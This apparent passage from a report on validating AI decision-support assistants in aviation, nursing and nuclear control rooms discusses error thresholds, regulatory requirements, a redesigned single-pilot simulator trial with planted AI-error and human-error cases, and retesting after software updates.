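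Severe failures need individual examination even if the total passes. If a crew lands on a runway too short for its aircraft, that counts as one miss among 60, and the other 59 catches would comfortably pass. Testers should reconstruct the flight to find out whether the assistant caused the error, whether the crew could see the evidence of the error, and whether the same fault could appear elsewhere. People outside the design team should decide what to do next, since designers will be tempted to blame the crew. One severe failure need not rule out a product, because today's crews make serious mistakes too, but it should delay approval until somebody has explained it and tested the remedy.

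### A simulation of error thresholds in nursing

Some developers would prefer a single figure for how accurate a model has to be. Tajima (2026), in *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, calculated such figures with a simulation. It assumes that a nurse follows the AI with probability *R*:

*R* = 0.471 + 0.201*A* − 0.20*E* + 0.20*C* + 0.10*AE* + 0.10*AC*

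*A* is the AI's accuracy, *E* is the nurse's years of experience divided by ten, and *C* is the complexity of the task, from 0 to 1. The predicted error rate is *R* × (1 − *A*), the probability that the AI is wrong and the nurse follows it. When a new nurse does a highly complex task with an AI that is 90% accurate, *R* is about 0.94 and the predicted error rate is 9.4%. Turning the calculation round gives the accuracy needed for a given error rate:

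| Nurse and task | Accuracy needed for under 10% errors | Accuracy needed for under 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| New nurse, high complexity | 89% | 78% |
| New nurse, low complexity | 85% | 67% |
| Ten years' experience, high complexity | 88% | 74% |
| Ten years' experience, low complexity | 81% | 54% |

The table is reasonable evidence that the required accuracy depends on who uses the AI and for what. The figures would be unsafe as pass marks, and Tajima presents them as illustrations. Only the first two coefficients come from data, on 3,502 online workers who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. The other four are assumptions.

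A deeper problem with *R* is that it is based on agreement rates, which also count people who would have given the same answer anyway. The simulation also uses the same *R* whether a recommendation is right or wrong, so the simulated nurses cannot notice even an obvious mistake.

In one of Tajima's variations on the model, nurses catch half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed. The AI accuracy needed to keep a new nurse's error rate on a complex task under 20% then falls from 78% to 52%. Another variation also counts the mistakes nurses make when they reject the AI's advice. The error rate is then *R*(1 − *A*) + (1 − *R*)(1 − *p*), where *p* is the accuracy of the nurse's own judgement. On a simple task, the experienced nurse follows even a perfect AI only 57% of the time. If her own judgement is right 70% of the time, about 13% of her decisions are still wrong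 (0.43 × 0.30), so improving the AI cannot bring her error rate below 10%.

A hospital would therefore need to know how often its nurses catch wrong advice and how often they accept correct advice. AI-error and human-error cases measure these two rates, so the simulation is more useful for planning a trial than for replacing one.

### Validation of nuclear control rooms

Nuclear power has the most developed model for such a trial. Before operators use a new control room, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) expects an integrated system validation, in which crews work through planned events in a simulator with the final displays, procedures and staffing. *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) sets out the method for the NRC. The current criteria are in the third revision of the NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (NUREG-0711). The NRC's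 latest guidelines on control-room interfaces still refer to that revision (O'Hara, Fleger and colleagues, 2026).

The choice of events comes close to two-sided testing. Companies must include failures of sensors, alarms, displays and computer-based procedures, and situations where people must monitor an automatic system that matters for safety. They must also include situations designed to make people err, so that testers can see whether the system tolerates the error and the crew recover. In one of the NRC's examples, a steam generator tube ruptures when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have failed. The remaining signs, slight changes in pressure and water level, could have other causes, so the crew must use their knowledge of the plant to work out what has happened.

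The NRC also tries to prevent trials that make the product look better than it is. Companies may not favour textbook accidents, events that are easy to simulate, or events in which they expect only good outcomes. The validation team must never have worked on the design. The participants should be representative plant personnel, such as licensed operators, and the company may not pick crews known for good performance. The crews train until their performance is stable, but not on the test events.

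Since few crews take part, the NRC advises against assigning events to them at random. Each crew should get a similar range of events, and the order should vary. Before the trial, the company labels every measure as pass/fail or diagnostic. Time to shut down a system might be pass/fail, and a workload rating that helps explain a slow response might be diagnostic. Failures on pass/fail measures must be resolved before acceptance. The company must also allow a margin of error, since performance may vary more in service than in the trial. Other people must check the analysis.

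Developers of AI support systems could adopt nearly all of this, but they would have to add tests of the assistant's advice. A failed display usually shows a wrong value or nothing, while an AI assistant can give persuasive reasons for a wrong answer. The NRC's error situations test whether the crew recover, perhaps with the help of alarms. The criteria do not cover whether an assistant objects, maintains its objection under pressure, or talks a crew out of a correct plan. They also leave the company to set the numerical pass marks.

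### What regulators and reporting guidelines ask for

Aviation rules already deal with errors by both the equipment and the crew, though not as planned test cases. As Neogi and colleagues explain, one US rule for airliners limits how often equipment may fail dangerously and requires alerts that let the crew respond. Another requires designers, as far as practicable, to let the crew manage errors that arise from foreseeable use of the equipment. Both rules implicitly treat the aircraft as the pilots' tool, not as something that might dispute their plan.

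In Europe, the rules for AI in aviation are still being written. On 10 November 2025, EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on trustworthy AI. EASA says the proposal responds to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (Chapter III, Section 2). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. EASA confirms in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* that the second proposal is meant to connect this general framework to the existing regulations for each part of aviation.

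EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the human role they expect is realistic in normal and abnormal operations. It also wants assurance to depend on risk. A tool may not need separate qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This exception makes AI-error cases especially important. If a manufacturer claims that an engineer checks every output, the authority should ask how many planted errors the engineer caught.

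Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage foreseeable risks and to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance, which supports setting pass marks early. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect anomalies, stay aware of their own tendency to rely on them too much, and override their output. Providers will find this hard to demonstrate without cases where the AI is wrong, but Article 14 does not prescribe such cases, and neither article requires the AI to correct the person.

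These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act itself lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws. Even then, the two articles will apply to aircraft only through aviation law.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates much medical software as a device. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends a validation test in which at least 15 people from each distinct group of users carry out the critical tasks, and the manufacturer investigates every serious use error. Fifteen people are enough to reveal common problems, but an error that one user in 20 makes has only a 54% chance of appearing at all. In 2021 the FDA and the Canadian and British regulators published principles for machine learning that emphasise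 the performance of the "human-AI team" over that of the model alone.

Some software for clinicians is exempt from device regulation. One legal condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them. The FDA revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. A developer could use cases where the AI is wrong to check whether clinicians do review the basis for its recommendations.

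DECIDE-AI, a 2022 guideline from an international group of researchers, covers the reporting of early clinical studies of AI decision support. Under it, researchers should report errors by the system and its users, cases where users did not follow the system's recommendations, and cases where users changed their minds because of the system. A study can fully follow the guideline even if no serious error occurred.

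| Source | AI-error cases | Human-error cases |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, NUREG-0711 | Requires failures of instruments, displays and automation | Requires situations that provoke errors, but no AI that objects |
| US airliner rules | Require analysis of equipment failures | Require equipment that helps crews manage errors |
| EASA's questions for authorities | Ask for evidence on abnormal and edge-case conditions | Not named |
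| AI Act, Articles 9 and 14 | Implied by the duty to enable people to detect anomalies and override | Not named |
| FDA, human factors guidance | Relevant where wrong output affects a critical task | Observes users' errors, but does not require the AI to correct them |
| DECIDE-AI | Asks for a report of errors that occur | Asks for a report of users' errors and changes of mind |

None of these sources explicitly requires both kinds of error case. The NRC comes closest, and most of the others pay more attention to people catching the machine's errors than to the machine catching theirs. This is understandable for a regulator mainly worried that a new product might do harm. But if a developer claims that an assistant will catch pilots' mistakes, or wants it to replace a colleague who does, the regulator has good reason to ask for cases where the pilot is wrong as well.

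### The single-pilot trial, redesigned

The trial by Minaskan and colleagues is a good starting point for a two-sided test because the flight to Bremen already puts the pilot under pressure, with shifting wind, an electrical fault and limited fuel. A truck blocks runway 27, so the pilot has to go around and try to land again. The second runway is assumed here to be runway 09, the same strip used in the opposite direction.

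The redesign below is illustrative, and its numbers are not recommended standards. It has three groups: 60 single pilots with the assistant Jack, 60 single pilots without it, and 60 two-pilot crews without it. Each pilot with Jack meets every case once.

| Case | What happens | Main measures | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | Jack gives correct fuel and runway data | Needless objections; time to decide | Objections to at most 1% of 1,000 scripted right plans; decisions no slower than in two-pilot crews |
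| AI error: false advice | Jack uses the old wind and recommends runway 27; the tower's report contradicts it | Share of pilots who reject 27 before the final approach | At least 54 of 60 |
| AI error: omission | Jack's summary leaves out a system that the electrical fault has disabled; the aircraft's own display lists it | Share who discover the omission before landing | At least 54 of 60 |
| Human error | A fuel estimate from before the go-around tempts the pilot to delay the landing | Timely objection by Jack; uptake; flights in which the wrong plan remains | Timely objection to 95% of 300 scripted wrong plans; fewer wrong plans remain than among pilots alone, and at most 15 points more than in two-pilot crews |
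| False correction | The pilot correctly heads for 09; Jack objects that the truck is still there, although the tower has reported it gone | Share who check and keep 09; whether Jack withdraws | At least 54 of 60 keep 09; Jack withdraws whenever the pilot cites the tower |
| Both wrong | Pilot and Jack rely on the same old wind report; the tower gives the new wind with the landing clearance | Whether the new report prompts a fresh decision, and who notices | No numerical mark; testers examine every miss |

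Any flight that ends with empty tanks or an aircraft off the runway gets an individual review, whatever its case type. The trial still includes workload and situation awareness questionnaires because they can help explain failures, but good ratings cannot cancel them.

The first error must surprise the pilot, so each pilot gets one randomly chosen error on the full flight to Bremen. The other cases follow in a varied order, as shorter flights at other airports with equivalent faults. The testers report the first errors separately, but those figures will be rough because there are only about a dozen first errors of each kind.

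Not every pilot will be misled by the old fuel estimate, but the comparison with the other groups still counts all 60 flights because Jack may have prevented some mistakes from the start. If wrong plans remain in 10% of flights both with Jack and with two-pilot crews, a trial with 60 flights per group has a 78% chance of ruling out a rate with Jack that is more than 15 percentage points higher. An authority could reasonably consider 15 points far too wide a margin for replacing a first officer, and a stricter margin would require a larger trial.

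A hidden operator can still play Jack when the testers need Jack to make a particular mistake. The scripted tests of objections require the real software. The human-error flights also require it if the developer wants to credit Jack with the corrections, because an operator who knows the scenario would always notice the wrong fuel plan.

The plan requires 240 pilots, compared with 32 in the original study. Most research projects could not afford that many. A project with 25 pilots can fly the same cases to find bad designs and severe failures. It should publish the counts with their confidence intervals and leave the claim of equal safety to a later trial.

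### Retesting after updates and monitoring in use

A validation result applies only to the version that people tested. An update can raise the model's accuracy and still make joint performance worse if the new errors are harder to catch. Suppose the old assistant was wrong in 5 of 100 diversions, always about closed runways, and crews had learned to catch 4 of those errors. The new version is wrong in only 3 of 100, all about fuel, and crews catch 1. The model's accuracy has risen from 95% to 97%, but uncaught errors have doubled from 1 to 2.

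Cummings calls for routine tests with people after meaningful software changes, and acknowledges that nobody has yet defined "meaningful". The NRC's rule for control rooms is a workable starting point. The NRC expects a validation when a modification may change people's tasks or the demands of those tasks, or may affect displays and procedures in a way that could worsen performance. Minor changes may not need one.

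This suggests different levels of retesting for an AI support system. After every update, the developer reruns the model tests and the scripted conversations, which need no participants. If these reveal new kinds of error, or if the update changes when the assistant objects or how it presents advice, people have to fly the affected cases again. The participants should include experienced users of the old version, because habits that suited it may be wrong for the new one. An assistant that receives a new task or more authority needs a full validation. When a retest checks the fix for an earlier failure, the NRC generally expects the company to use the method that first revealed the problem.

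The FDA lets manufacturers of AI-enabled devices submit a plan for future changes along with the product. The plan must describe the changes and how the manufacturer will test them. If the FDA approves it, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. A developer could include the error cases and their pass marks in the plan, so that no one has to renegotiate them when a release is due.

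Even an unchanged model can become less reliable as airports, patients or working habits change. EASA suggests that authorities ask how the operator will detect declining performance, shifts in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour after deployment. The operator can track how often crews override the assistant, how often they dismiss its objections, and how long they look at a proposal before accepting it. A change in any of these is a reason to investigate. For example, a falling override rate could mean that the assistant has improved or that crews have stopped checking.

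Everyday records will rarely be enough to tell which it is. If a group of airlines makes 2,000 diversions a year and the assistant is wrong in one of every 500, its crews meet four AI errors a year, and some may never be noticed. Airline pilots already return to the simulator regularly for training and checks. If 500 crews a year each met one AI-error case there, the airlines could measure a catch rate of 80% to within about 3.5 percentage points. A human-error case in the same session would show whether captains still act on the assistant's objections. The airlines should decide in advance which results would lead them to retrain crews, restrict the assistant to certain tasks or switch it off.
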